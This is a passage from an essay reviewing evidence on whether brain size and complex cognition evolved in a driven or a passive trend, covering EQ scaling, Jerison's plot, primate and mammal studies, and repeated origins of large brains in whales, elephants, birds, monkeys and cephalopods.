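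Venditti and colleagues think that no single exponent is right. With a single exponent, brain mass plotted against body mass on logarithmic scales would form a straight line, but their data on 1,504 mammal species form a curve that flattens as body mass increases. For a given change in body mass, brain size changes about 44% less in the largest mammals than in the smallest. A straight line therefore predicts brains that are too big for very large animals, which gives those animals low EQs. The sperm whale has a brain of up to 9.2 kg, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Jerison's formula predicts about 14 kg for a 40-tonne whale, so its EQ is about 0.66, lower than the mouse lemur's. Joanna Baker, one of Venditti's co-authors, calls the flattening a "curious ceiling" in *Brain size riddle solved* (2024). She says that something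 stops brains from getting too big in the largest animals, possibly the resources they need, and that birds show a similar curve.

EQ also changes when only body mass changes. If a lineage's body mass halves while its brain stays the same size, its EQ rises by 59%. The connection between EQ and intelligence is also uncertain. Lineweaver accepts EQ as arguably the most objective way to compare intelligence between groups. *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size* notes that the link between relative brain size and complex behaviour is controversial, though research on several mammals and birds supports it. Within primates, absolute brain volume predicts cognitive ability better than measures that correct for body mass, according to *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*. Even a clear rise in EQ would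 therefore be only partial evidence that animals had become more intelligent.

### Jerison's plot

Jerison's best-known plot shows the relative brain size (EQ) of groups of vertebrates over the past 200 million years. In Lineweaver's updated version, nearly all the lines start in the lower left corner, with tiny brains, and the human line rises to the upper right. He estimates that the last common ancestor of birds and humans, which lived about 310 million years ago, had an EQ below 0.1. Birds now have an EQ of about 0.8 and humans, on his rounded figures, about 8. The last common ancestor of humans and hoofed mammals lived about 85 million years ago and had an EQ of about 0.2. Hoofed mammals and carnivores now have an EQ of about 1.

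Drake read this record as a steady increase. He told Lineweaver that "we see this effect in all varieties of animals" and concluded that it was no fluke. If he is right, our kind of intelligence is the furthest point so far in a trend that most animals share.

Lineweaver objects that humans chose to plot brain size because it is a trait in which we are extreme. Every species has some such trait. A feature that is extreme today must have come from something less extreme, so a plot of its history is almost bound to rise towards the present. He imagines a "nasalization quotient", the length of an animal's nose divided by the length of its body. Elephants have the highest score, and their ancestors' noses get shorter the further back one looks. The same kind of plot for elephants would therefore appear to show 200 million years of progress towards the trunk, but nobody concludes that evolution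 favours long noses in general. Humans also have extremely small olfactory lobes, the parts of the brain that handle smell, and by the same method one could "discover" a general trend towards losing them.

This is a good reason to ignore the human line, since we knew before looking that it would rise, but it is not a reason to ignore the other rising lines. Lineweaver redraws the plot without birds, dolphins, and the hoofed mammals and carnivores, and points out that every remaining line outside our own ancestry is flat. He admits that the lines he removed look like evidence for Drake's trend. His reply, the argument about shared genetic switches, is about whether these lineages are independent, not whether their brains grew.

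He also objects to how the plot groups species. Humans and dolphins each get their own line, while another single line stands for thousands of species of archaic mammals, which hides all the variation within that group. Lineweaver calls this gerrymandering. He predicts that if every species were plotted, some lines would go up, some would go down and the vast majority would stay level, but he did not have the data to show this. Shultz and Dunbar (2010), in *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals*, think Jerison's data are better evidence that relative brain sizes became more varied over time than that selection favoured larger ones.

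### Passive and driven trends

In a driven trend, increases are favoured over decreases across many lineages. In a passive trend, lineages spread out from a starting point near a lower limit. Because they cannot go below the limit, they can spread only upward, so greater variety raises the average and the maximum without any selection for higher values.

A small random walk shows how this works. 1,024 lineages start at a brain size of 0. At each step, a separate coin toss moves each lineage up by 1 on heads or down by 1 on tails, except that a lineage at 0 stays there on tails. The table gives the typical outcome.

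| Steps taken | Lineages at 0 | Mean | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 512 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 384 | 1.19 | 4 |
| 10 | 252 | 2.08 | 10 |

The coin is fair throughout, yet the mean more than doubles between the second step and the tenth. The entire increase comes from the floor, which blocks half the moves of any lineage on it. Without the floor, the mean would stay at 0 and the highest value would still reach 10.

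The example also illustrates Lineweaver's point about elephants. The one lineage that reaches 10 has gone up ten times in a row. If its members plotted their own ancestry, they would see only increases and might well suspect that something was driving them, even though 0 is still the most common value among the lineages.

In 1994 the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea proposed three ways to tell the two kinds of trend apart. The simplest is to check whether the minimum rises. In a passive trend, some lineages stay near the floor, as 252 do here after ten steps. A strong drive tends to carry the whole group upwards, including the minimum.

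In the ancestor–descendant test, a biologist counts how often descendants have higher or lower values than their ancestors. The count should use lineages well away from the floor, where they can move in either direction. Increases and decreases should be about equally common if the trend is passive, and increases should clearly outnumber decreases if it is driven. Suppose we take the 45 lineages that stand at 5 after ten steps and follow them for four more. The floor is too far below them to block any move, so with a fair coin their mean should still be 5. If the coin came up heads 60% of the time, the mean should be 5.8.

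The subclade test compares the distribution of values in a smaller group with that of the larger group it belongs to. Passive spreading gives the whole group a long tail of high values, because the lower limit blocks spread in the other direction. A subgroup that evolved far from that limit should spread about equally in both directions. If it has the same long upper tail as the whole group, the trend is probably driven, meaning that its cause acts on lineages everywhere.

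For absolute brain size in mammals, the minimum test points to a passive trend. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes the earliest mammals, more than 200 million years ago, as small-brained, shrew-like creatures. The Etruscan pygmy shrew still has a brain of less than 0.1 g, about one ninety-thousandth of a sperm whale's. But the test could easily miss strong selection for larger brains in a few branches if shrews stayed the same, so the comparison has to be made branch by branch.

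### Primates

Primates provide the clearest case of a driven trend. Montgomery and colleagues used brain and body masses from 37 living and 23 extinct species to estimate the values for their ancestors at each fork in the family tree. They then compared a model in which a trait changes with no preferred direction with one in which it tends to move one way. They measured support for the directional model with a Bayes factor. On the scale they used, a value above 2 counts as support and a value above 10 as very strong support. The factor was 6.4 for brain mass, 13.9 for brain mass relative to body mass and −1.2 for body mass, so the evidence favoured a directional trend in primate brain size but not in body size.

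Montgomery and colleagues also made something close to McShea's ancestor–descendant count. Body mass fell along 46% of the branches, close to the half expected by chance. Absolute brain mass fell along only 10 of 70 branches, and relative brain mass along only 3. Estimates of ancestors smooth over short-lived declines, so the true figures are probably less lopsided, but this smoothing is unlikely to explain the contrast between brains and bodies. By their estimate, the minimum relative brain size also rose, because the last common ancestor of living primates had a smaller brain for its body than any primate alive today.

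This contradicts Lineweaver's plot, in which prosimians (lemurs and similar primates), monkeys and apes all stay level after separating from the human line. It does not contradict his main claim, because primates are only one of many orders, and humans belong to it.

### Other mammals

Shultz and Dunbar asked whether the same thing happened elsewhere. They collected brain and body sizes for 511 living and fossil species from six orders, along with the date at which each genus first appeared. For each group they calculated whether later arrivals had larger brains than earlier ones of the same body size. Across all 511 species they did, but the trend differed greatly between orders. Primates had the steepest rise, about five times as steep as that of the carnivores. Brain size relative to body size also rose in whales and in the order of horses, rhinoceroses and tapirs. It did not rise significantly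 in even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and cattle, or in insectivores.

Trends also differed within orders. Among carnivores, brains grew in the branch that contains dogs and bears but not significantly in the branch that contains cats. Among even-toed hoofed mammals, brains grew in camels and their relatives, although no rise was visible in the order as a whole. Shultz and Dunbar connect these differences with social life, because the groups with the steepest rises have the most living species in stable social groups. The correlation across orders is 0.92, but it rests on only six data points. Their fossil sample was also uneven, with only four insectivore species, so the lack of a trend in insectivores is weak evidence that their brains did not grow.

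The period after the asteroid impact provides a more direct test of Drake's suggestion that mass extinctions favour animals with better brains. *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Bertrand 2022) reports scans of newly discovered skulls from the Paleocene, the first 10 million years after the impact. Brain size relative to body size had fallen, because mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains once the big dinosaurs were gone. Science News' *Mammals’ bodies outpaced their brains right after the dinosaurs died* reports that this lasted at least 10 million years, and that Bertrand at first assumed she had made a mistake.

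She explains this by pointing out that large brains take a lot of energy to maintain. In the Royal Belgian Institute of Natural Sciences' *Mammals put brawn before brains to survive post-dinosaur world*, she says that unless mammals needed such brains to get food, they would probably have harmed the animals' chances in the chaos after the impact. The fossils do not show which individuals survived the impact itself, so they can't completely rule out Drake's suggestion. They do show that the extinction brought no quick shift towards brainier mammals. Several lineages separately evolved large brains later, in the Eocene, mainly because the regions that handle the senses expanded. Drake could fairly reply that the extinction gave these lineages their opportunity, but a delay of ten million years and a fall in the meantime do not fit a steady increase.

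In *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021) found similar changes in several directions across a much larger sample of 1,311 living and 107 extinct species from 21 orders. They sorted mammals into 30 groups, each with its own relationship between brain and body size. Many lineages, including sloths, armadillos, rabbits and squirrels, kept the relationship they had inherited from the earliest mammals in the sample. Bats, marsupials and many rodents ended up with relatively small brains because their brains had shrunk more than their bodies. Elephants, dolphins and the human line shifted towards relatively large brains. This is close to what Lineweaver predicted a plot of all species would show.

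Smaers and colleagues also found that changes in body size lay behind many of these shifts. Seals, for example, evolved a wide range of body sizes without a matching range of brain sizes. EQ therefore gives misleading comparisons between groups whose brains scale with their bodies at different rates. But their journal article also reports that average brain size was more flexible than average body size in almost every mammal group, with the early toothed whales as the notable exception, so it would be a mistake to conclude that mammals mostly raised their EQ scores by shrinking. The Natural History Museum's *Evolving a bigger brain isn't always about intelligence* comes close to that conclusion when it describes smaller bodies as the more common cause.

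Venditti and colleagues tested again for a general trend, using the curve instead of the straight line. They estimated how much relative brain size had changed along every branch of the mammal family tree, then added up the changes on the path to each living species. If the changes had been random in direction, species with more total change would have relative brain sizes no larger, on average, than species with less. Across all mammals, species with more change had relatively larger brains, so the changes must have been mostly upwards. But when the researchers let each order have its own trend, they found a significant one only in primates, carnivores and rodents, and it was strongest in primates. Primate brains grew along more than 80% of branches, while primate bodies grew along fewer than 65%, and the rise in relative brain size has lasted over 55 million years.

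Smaers and colleagues explain the data with 30 different relationships and Venditti and colleagues with one curve, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile. The curve did much better than a model with a separate straight line for each order, but many of the 30 groups are smaller than orders, so that comparison does not settle which account is right. Neither team found a general trend, but their disagreement affects how much of the variation among mammals needs a biological explanation.

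| Group | Shultz and Dunbar | Venditti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | Rise, the steepest | Rise, the strongest |
| Carnivores | Rise, mainly in the dog and bear branch | Rise |
| Rodents | Not included | Rise |
| Whales and dolphins | Rise | No significant trend |
| Even-toed hoofed mammals | No significant trend, except in camels and relatives | No significant trend |
| Insectivores | No significant trend | No significant trend |
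| Bats | Not included | No significant trend |

The evidence for a driven trend is therefore strong in primates and reasonably good in carnivores, but in rodents it depends on one analysis. The studies disagree about whales, perhaps because Shultz and Dunbar compared dates of first appearance while Venditti and colleagues relied on estimated amounts of change. If whale brains grew in a few bursts with long pauses between them, the two methods could well produce different results.

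### Do brains lag behind bodies?

According to an old idea, the brain lag hypothesis, body size evolves first and the brain takes time to catch up. A species whose body has recently grown would temporarily have a small brain for its size, and much of the later rise in its relative brain size would only restore the normal proportion. Venditti and colleagues think the apparent lags are artefacts of fitting straight lines to a curved relationship between brain and body size.

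Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, argues that primate brain size does lag behind body size in evolution, but in an odd way. He revisited a test by Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn that had found no lag. In each of 31 pairs of related primates, the test compares the larger-bodied species' brain with the size its extra weight predicts. If brains lag, the larger species' brain should be smaller than predicted in pairs that separated recently and as large as predicted in pairs that separated long ago.

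An ordinary regression again found no significant effect with Deaner and Nunn's dates, but with newer dates from genetic comparisons it found one that accounts for about 20% of the variation among pairs. Dunbar then sorted the pairs into five clusters and obtained much tighter fits. Those fits deserve less weight than they seem to, because he grouped the pairs by their distance from a rising line, and points at a similar distance from a rising line will naturally fall along a rising line of their own. He also fitted straight lines on logarithmic scales, so his analysis does not rule out the explanation that Venditti and colleagues prefer.

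Once the brain catches up with the body, it seems to settle at the expected size in lemurs and their relatives, but in many monkeys and apes it passes that size and keeps growing. A simple lag would not produce that, so if the result holds, something else was favouring larger brains. Dunbar suggests that it was life in large groups, which protects primates from predators but makes heavy mental demands, and that a diet richer in fruit supplied the energy for the extra brain tissue. In his data, species with larger brains for their bodies tend to live in larger groups and, more weakly, to eat more fruit. His statistical analysis of cause and effect suggests that group size drove brain size, which in turn drove body size. That order is hard to reconcile with the idea that bodies change first, and correlations among living species can't firmly establish it.

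The analysis adds some support for a driven trend in monkeys and apes, but it covers only primates. If Dunbar is right about the cause, the trend depended on a particular way of life, so we should not expect it in animals that deal with predators differently.

### What a passive trend still predicts

Even without a general drive towards them, large brains may be likely to appear eventually. In the random walk, no lineage has reached 5 after four steps, but about 11% are at 5 or above after ten steps and about 43% after 40. Nothing favours high values, but with enough lineages and enough time, some pass any given level. Marc Bogonovich (2011) and Jean-Pierre Rospars (2013) both considered such models, which they describe as diffusion, for the evolution of intelligence. On this view, the human brain is at the far end of a spread, and some lineage was bound to end up there.

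However, diffusion is slow. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time, so getting twice as far takes about four times as long. The largest relative brain sizes in the fossil record rise more steeply than that. In 1983 the palaeontologist Dale Russell fitted them with an exponential curve, on which the highest EQ doubles roughly every 51 million years. Bogonovich's modelling suggested that diffusion alone might not be enough to produce so steep a rise.

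A growing number of species could be that factor. Suppose the number of lineages doubles at regular intervals. Each doubling adds new lineages, many of which start with brains that are already large, so the record for brain size rises at a steady pace. If brains change by percentages rather than fixed amounts, that steady pace means exponential growth. This explanation doesn't require selection for intelligence. But some palaeontologists think that species numbers level off as habitats fill up, which would end the growth in species that the explanation depends on.

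Russell's curve is also weaker evidence than it looks. For the oldest periods, he used living animals such as lampreys and coelacanths as stand-ins for their extinct relatives. The most recent points are *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, and Lineweaver's objection about the human line applies to them, so we can't use the final part of the curve to judge how steeply we should have expected brains to grow.

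A passive trend might even be more useful than a driven one for thinking about other planets. The drive in primates may depend on hands, eyes, fruit and large groups, which animals elsewhere need not have. A passive trend needs only animals that start with little or no brain, inherited variation in brain size, and time. If those are enough, the rise in brain size should not depend much on the genes and cells that Earth's animals happen to share.

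Diffusion is probably not quite enough. The coin in the example is fair at every height, but larger brains need more energy. If that makes decreases more common than increases above a certain size, lineages will collect below that size and rarely exceed it, however long they have. The small-brained mammals of the Paleocene and the flattening curve in the largest animals are both signs that the energy requirement matters. Diffusion should then produce a spread of brain sizes up to some limit that depends on animals' diet and way of life. Humans show that this limit can be high enough for technology in at least one lineage, but not how often it is.

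## Large brains in separate lineages: whales, elephants, birds, monkeys and octopuses

The second premise also includes the claim that large brains and complex cognition evolved repeatedly. This could be true without any general growth in brains, as long as several lineages began with ordinary brains and separately evolved much larger or more capable ones. For each candidate lineage, we need to know what its ancestors' brains were like, when those brains changed, and whether the living animals solve problems flexibly or just have a lot of brain tissue.

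### Toothed whales

Whales descend from hoofed land mammals, and their closest living relatives are hippos. The last common ancestor of whales and hippos had an estimated EQ of about 0.47, less than half the average for living mammals (Mussini 2023, *Children of time*, citing Montgomery, Geisler and colleagues 2013, *The evolutionary history of cetacean brain and body size*). EQ had changed little in the first fully aquatic whales, but then seems to have risen in two bursts. By about 35 million years ago it had reached about 1.4 in the last common ancestor of all living whales. It rose again 15 to 20 million years ago, at the origin of the group that includes dolphins and porpoises. Dolphins now have EQs of about 4 to 5, higher than those of any primate except humans. Montgomery and colleagues point out that, until recently, toothed whales had the largest relative brains of any mammals.

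Baleen whales, which filter their food from the water, have a mean EQ of only 0.21, according to *Genetic basis of brain size evolution in cetaceans*, because their bodies grew much faster than their brains. EQ rose in early toothed whales, however, and *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* attributes the rise to a large decrease in body size and a more moderate increase in brain size.

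The first burst may not have happened when most studies say it did. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, noticed that researchers had estimated the weights of the oldest whales from their backbones or body length, but the weights of later whales from the width of the bony knobs that join the skull to the neck. The method changed exactly where relative brain size seemed to jump. When Waugh and Thewissen used the skull knobs throughout, the jump disappeared, and a significant rise appeared about five million years earlier, among whales that were not yet toothed whales in the modern sense. They had only seven early whales to work with, so the new date is also uncertain. In addition, *New records of the dolphin Albertocetus meffordorum* reports that one of the seven early toothed whales in the older data was really a small relative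 of the baleen whales.

Published EQs for living dolphins also vary, and Lineweaver's figure is higher than 4 to 5. Much of the variation comes from the choice of exponent and of the animals that set the average. For a 200 kg dolphin with a 1.7 kg brain, Jerison's formula gives an EQ of about 4.1, while an exponent of 0.75, fitted to mammals in general, gives about 3.3. Waugh and Thewissen prefer to compare whales with their hoofed relatives on land, for which the exponent is 0.56, and that gives about 5.0. EQs for fossil whales are harder to estimate because a whale's brain does not fill its skull as most mammals' brains do. In one bowhead whale, fluid, membranes and blood vessels took up two thirds of the space. But all three formulas put dolphins at several times the average, so it is safe to conclude that their brains became unusually large.

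In a 1995 behavioural experiment, J. David Smith and colleagues trained a bottlenose dolphin to press one paddle when it heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and another when the tone was lower. A third paddle let it decline to choose. The dolphin used the third paddle mostly for tones close to 2,100 hertz, where it often made mistakes, which suggests that it could tell when it was unsure. It may instead have simply learned which tones led to a reward less often, and the experiment tested only one animal. But Mussini cites a wider body of work in which whales and dolphins match or outperform monkeys and apes on tests of memory and of this kind of self-monitoring. Some wild populations also pass on tool use by social learning.

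### Elephants

The oldest known cast of an elephant relative's brain cavity comes from *Moeritherium*, which lived in Egypt about 35 million years ago. The animal weighed around 810 kg and had a brain of only about 220 g. Benoit, Legendre and colleagues give it an EQ of 0.20 in *Brain evolution in Proboscidea (Mammalia, Afrotheria) across the Cenozoic* (2019). The living elephants in their data have brains of 3.7 to 8.3 kg and EQs from about 0.9 to 2.2. The average they used to calculate EQ excludes whales and primates, so these numbers are not strictly comparable with those for dolphins.

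Benoit and colleagues estimated brain and body sizes at each fork of the elephant family tree. At first brains and bodies grew in proportion. Then, between one fork and the next, about 26 million years ago, brain mass grew 3.6-fold and body mass 2.3-fold, which raised the EQ from 0.30 to 0.73. By about 20 million years ago the EQ was 1.09, and it has changed little since in the line that led to modern elephants. Paul Manger, a co-author, had argued earlier that elephants have big brains simply because they have big bodies. That fits most of the record, but not the two periods when brains outpaced bodies. Africa was dry during both periods, and a better memory for distant water holes may have helped, though no fossil evidence supports this. The study includes only 12 species, so the dates of the two rises are approximate.

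*Palaeoloxodon falconeri*, a dwarf elephant that lived in Sicily about half a million years ago, has by far the highest EQ in the study, 4.81, which is as high as a dolphin's. It weighed about 168 kg and had a brain of about 1.65 kg. One specimen of its much larger relative *Palaeoloxodon antiquus* weighed about 3,650 kg and had a brain of about 5 kg, for an EQ of 1.54. If the dwarf descended from animals like that, its EQ tripled while its brain lost two thirds of its mass. Mussini notes that the dwarf lived long and matured late, as humans do, and speculates that it had more of the foundations for culture than other elephants. But its high EQ is at least as likely to reflect a limit on how far an elephant's brain can shrink with its body and still work properly, so the dwarf should not count as a further origin of intelligence.

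The case for full-sized elephants is stronger. Wild ones break off and trim branches to swat flies. In 2011 Preston Foerder and colleagues described Kandula, a young captive elephant presented with food hung out of reach. After several sessions without success, he rolled a large plastic cube under the food and stood on it, with no sign of earlier trial and error. Because only one elephant did this, Mussini says only that elephants "possibly" solve such problems by insight.

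### Parrots and crows

*Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution* (Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues, 2020) compared more than 2,000 species of living and extinct birds and dinosaurs, and found that the evolution of flight brought no significant rise in relative brain size. *Archaeopteryx*, an early bird from about 150 million years ago, had about the same relative brain size as its dinosaur relatives. The main changes came soon after the asteroid impact, when several groups of birds evolved smaller bodies but their brains shrank less.

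Ksepka and colleagues suggest that larger-brained birds were more likely to survive and diversify after the impact. This supports Drake's idea about mass extinctions better than the evidence from mammals does, since mammals' relative brain size fell in the same period. But the largest relative brains among birds, those of parrots and corvids (crows, ravens and jays), evolved much later, in the Neogene, which began about 23 million years ago.

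Parrots and corvids evolved large brains for their body size in different ways. The ancestors of parrots had the same proportions as hawks, falcons and similar birds. Parrots now have only about 17% of those birds' average body mass, but about 61% of their brain mass. With Jerison's exponent of 2/3, we would expect about 31%, so parrots have about twice the expected brain mass. Corvids are about 5.5 times as heavy as the average for the perching birds they evolved from. We would expect their brains to be about 3.1 times as heavy, but they are about 4.5 times as heavy. In corvids, as in the human line, both brain and body grew, and the brain grew more than we would expect from the increase in body size.

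These birds also have more neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, than their brain mass suggests. For *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues broke brain tissue down into a liquid of free-floating cell nuclei and counted a small sample to estimate the number of neurons in the whole region. Parrots and songbirds, a group that includes corvids, had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Parrots had between 227 million and 3.14 billion neurons in the whole brain, and songbirds had between 136 million and 2.17 billion. The pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals, has as many neurons in some parrots and corvids as in some primates.

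The two groups also distribute their neurons differently. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* analysed the same counts and found that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps coordinate movement. This is some evidence that parrots and corvids evolved large brains separately, although they are fairly close relatives.

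Neuron counts help explain how such small brains do so well in experiments. Can Kabadayi and colleagues trained ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows to reach into the end of an opaque tube for food. They then switched to a transparent tube, so the birds had to resist pecking straight at the food they could see. The corvids did about as well as great apes, whose brains are many times larger. *Bird brains*, a commentary on the result, connects it with the birds' high neuron counts. But neuron count isn't the only thing that matters. Pigeons have only about a seventeenth as many pallial neurons as ravens, yet *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* lists experiments in which pigeons tell quantities apart and recognise complex patterns.

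The tube tests self-control, which is only a small part of complex cognition. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues tested planning in western scrub-jays, which are also corvids. The jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments, one where they always got breakfast and one where they never did. When the experimenters unexpectedly let them store food one evening, the jays put more of it in the compartment without breakfast. Parrots have shown comparable abilities. Wild Goffin's cockatoos make wedges, piercing tools and scoops and use them in sequence. Scientists once thought only primates used such tool sets.

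### How bird and mammal brains develop

Some sensory circuits look very similar in the brains of birds and mammals, but their neurons form at different times and in different regions. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) found these differences among chick, gecko and mouse embryos in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, which also examined which genes the cells use. The differences bear on whether birds and mammals inherited the circuits from their last common ancestor. If they did, the intelligence of crows and apes would be less independent than it appears. Marco Grillo, a co-author, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but develop in very different ways in the embryo (*Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms*, Stockholm University, 2025).

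Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues published a companion study, also in Science. The Basque neuroscience centre Achucarro announced both papers and quoted Fernando García-Moreno as saying that "most excitatory neurons have evolved in new and different ways in each species". Excitatory neurons make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory ones make them less likely to. The inhibitory types changed much less. Most of them are shared across reptiles, birds and mammals, according to *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, a study of the bird visual system.

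These results support convergence by showing that birds and mammals had already evolved different ways of building the pallium. That makes it less likely that crows and apes owe their problem-solving to a single inherited design. The results do not show that high intelligence evolved twice, because the circuits handle sight, hearing and touch, and the animals include chicks and geckos, which are not usually cited as examples of complex cognition. The finished structures also have some similarities. *Conscious birds* describes layers and columns in birds' sensory areas that resemble those of the mammalian cortex, though the rest of the bird pallium has no such structure.

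### Monkeys on two continents

The monkeys of the Americas separated from those of Africa and Asia more than 36 million years ago. The African and Asian branch later produced the apes, including humans. Early skulls suggest that both branches started with ordinary brains. Mussini reports estimates of about 1 for both, on a version of EQ that allows for how closely species are related. Living tarsiers, small solitary primates that don't use tools, have similar scores. Most apes now score between 3 and 4, as do the capuchins and spider monkeys of the Americas.

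Brains also grew more than once within each branch. They grew separately in Old World monkeys and in apes within the last 17 to 18 million years, and separately in capuchins and in spider monkeys after the living American monkeys began to diverge some 21 to 27 million years ago. Mussini concludes from comparisons of behaviour that high general intelligence almost certainly evolved at least three times in the African and Asian branch alone, in baboons, macaques and apes.

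Capuchins are the most informative case because they also use stone tools. Wild capuchins carry stones to hard surfaces and use them to crack nuts, and young ones learn the skill in the company of others. In 2009, Elisabetta Visalberghi and colleagues offered them artificial stones, some large but light. The monkeys generally chose the heavier stone even when it was smaller, often after tapping or lifting the stones. They were evidently judging which stone would work rather than relying on appearance alone.

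However, all these animals are primates with grasping hands and forward-facing eyes, and primates are the order with the clearest driven trend towards larger brains. Like the short-legged *Anolis* lizards on separate islands, they evolved similar traits from similar starting points. Their large brains are good evidence about what happens when evolution starts with a monkey, but weak evidence about other lineages.

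### Octopuses and their relatives

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are the clever animals most distantly related to humans. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates probably had no brain, so they cannot have inherited the layout of a vertebrate brain. This weakens Lineweaver's suggestion that inherited genetic switches explain the repeated growth of brains, but does not rule it out, because that ancestor passed on many genes, and perhaps nerve cells, to both groups.

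EQ formulas are based on vertebrates, so they are of no use for cephalopods, but experiments show that these animals have considerable abilities. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues let cuttlefish choose between eating a piece of prawn immediately and waiting for live shrimp, which they preferred. The cuttlefish waited up to about two minutes for the shrimp, which they lost if they took the prawn. When the shrimp stayed locked away, they took the prawn at once, so they were not simply slow to act. One species of octopus carries shells around and assembles them into a shelter when needed. Biologists treat this as a sign of planning, though a fixed habit of carrying shelter might look the same.

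Lineweaver used octopuses to argue against inevitability. Their line separated from ours nearly 600 million years ago, and if they have been clever for most of that time, intelligence can last for hundreds of millions of years without leading to technology. Mussini answers that octopus intelligence evolved long after the split. *Nautilus*, a living relative that has kept its external shell, has a simple ring-shaped brain that probably resembles those of the earliest cephalopods. Octopuses and cuttlefish descend from swimmers that reduced or lost their shells while fish were diversifying, which exposed them to predators. The octopus and cuttlefish lineages seem to have moved to the sea floor and shallow water independently and fairly recently. The vampire squid, a deep-sea relative of octopuses, has a small smooth brain, while several coastal octopuses have folded ones. Mussini infers that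 the folded brains evolved late, and probably several times.

He is right that an old split does not make an ability old. If it did, human intelligence would be nearly 600 million years old too. But his dates for octopuses are less secure than those for mammals and birds. Octopus brains leave no skull casts, so he must reconstruct their history from living species, and the vampire squid may have a simple brain because it adapted to the deep sea. He also grants that the last common ancestor of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish was already well above ordinary molluscs, and he places some of the later advances in the age of dinosaurs. Lineweaver could therefore still say that moderately clever cephalopods have existed for a very long time, though not for 600 million years.

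### A recent development

Apart from the cephalopods, nearly all of these lineages acquired their combination of large brains, social life and tool use after the Eocene, which ended about 34 million years ago. The period since then is roughly the last 6% of the history of animals.

| Lineage | Early relative brain size | Living animals | Approximate timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothed whales | EQ about 0.47 | 4 to 5 in dolphins | Bursts usually dated to 35 and 15–20 million years ago |
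| Elephants | EQ about 0.20 | 0.9 to 2.2 | 26 and 20 million years ago |
| Old World monkeys and apes | EQ about 1 | 3 to 4 in most apes | Last 18 million years |
| New World monkeys | EQ about 1 | 3 to 4 in capuchins and spider monkeys | Last 21–27 million years |
| Parrots | Similar to other land birds | Comparable to apes | Began 30–40 million years ago, highest in the last 23 million |
| Corvids | Similar to other perching birds | Comparable to apes | Last 15 million years or so |
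| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | Not measurable by EQ | Not measurable by EQ | Age of dinosaurs and later |

Mussini searched the fossil record for earlier animals that were just as clever but left no living descendants, and found no good candidates. Troodontids, the birdlike dinosaurs for which Dale Russell and Ron Séguin imagined a humanlike descendant in 1982, had unusually large brains for their time. But their relative brain sizes were like those of ostriches and chickens, and the fossils show no sustained growth in brain size. Ichthyosaurs looked like dolphins but had reptilian brains. *Kawingasaurus*, a burrowing relative of the mammals' ancestors from about 255 million years ago, had three times the EQ of similar animals of its day, but at 0.52 it would be well below average among mammals now. These comparisons assume that brain size and structure are a fair guide to intelligence.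 They make it unlikely that such clever vertebrates existed earlier, but they don't rule out clever soft-bodied animals.

Mussini prefers to explain these developments by diffusion among a growing number of species rather than by a single environmental trigger. Global cooling might have helped warm-blooded animals keep large brains from overheating, but primates and elephants enlarged their brains in warm climates, parrots probably did so before the main cooling, and octopuses are not warm-blooded. The asteroid impact came tens of millions of years too early to be the trigger.

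If he is right, the recency helps the inevitability thesis. Several lineages would have had a serious starting point for only a few tens of millions of years, so the absence of another technological species would not amount to 600 million years of repeated failure. But animals would also have needed more than half a billion years to reach that starting point, so "enough time" has to mean a very long time.

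He does not rule out that some of these rises in intelligence were connected. The animals affected one another. Fish hunted cephalopods, mammals competed with birds for food, and flowering plants may have supplied the energy for larger brains in both mammals and birds. If clever prey favours clever predators, several rises in intelligence could be parts of one event. A single cause is unlikely to explain them all, because the animals' circumstances vary so much, from African savannas to the open ocean, and dolphins and parrots hardly compete. But the cases are probably less independent than their family tree suggests.

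### How many independent origins?

The count depends on how different the lineages must have been at the start.

| Rule for counting | Lineages counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Their last common ancestor probably had no brain | Vertebrates; cephalopods | 2 |
| They also built their brains along different lines | Mammals; birds; cephalopods | 3 |
| Each began with an ordinary brain for its group | Toothed whales; elephants; Old World monkeys and apes; New World monkeys; parrots; corvids; cephalopods | 7 |
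| Every separate rise that Mussini describes | Toothed whales; elephants; baboons; macaques; apes; capuchins; spider monkeys; parrots; corvids; octopuses; squid; cuttlefish | 12 |

Even the longest list may be incomplete. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* compares tool-using birds and primates with tool-using fish, which would add another lineage if cracking shellfish against rocks counts as complex cognition. But we were certain to find complex cognition in our own lineage, so the apes should not count as evidence. Leaving them out reduces the last total to 11 and does not change the others, because monkeys, whales and elephants still represent the mammals.

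Three seems the fairest total for judging how much complex cognition depends on a particular kind of brain. Seven is more useful for predicting the outcome of a replay that starts with Earth's mammals, birds and cephalopods already in place. On either count, complex cognition can evolve repeatedly among animals, so this part of the second premise holds. But it is uncommon. Only two of the few dozen animal phyla have clearly produced it, and most mammals and birds have not evolved anything like the brains of dolphins or crows. The evidence that it can evolve without a vertebrate brain comes only from cephalopods.

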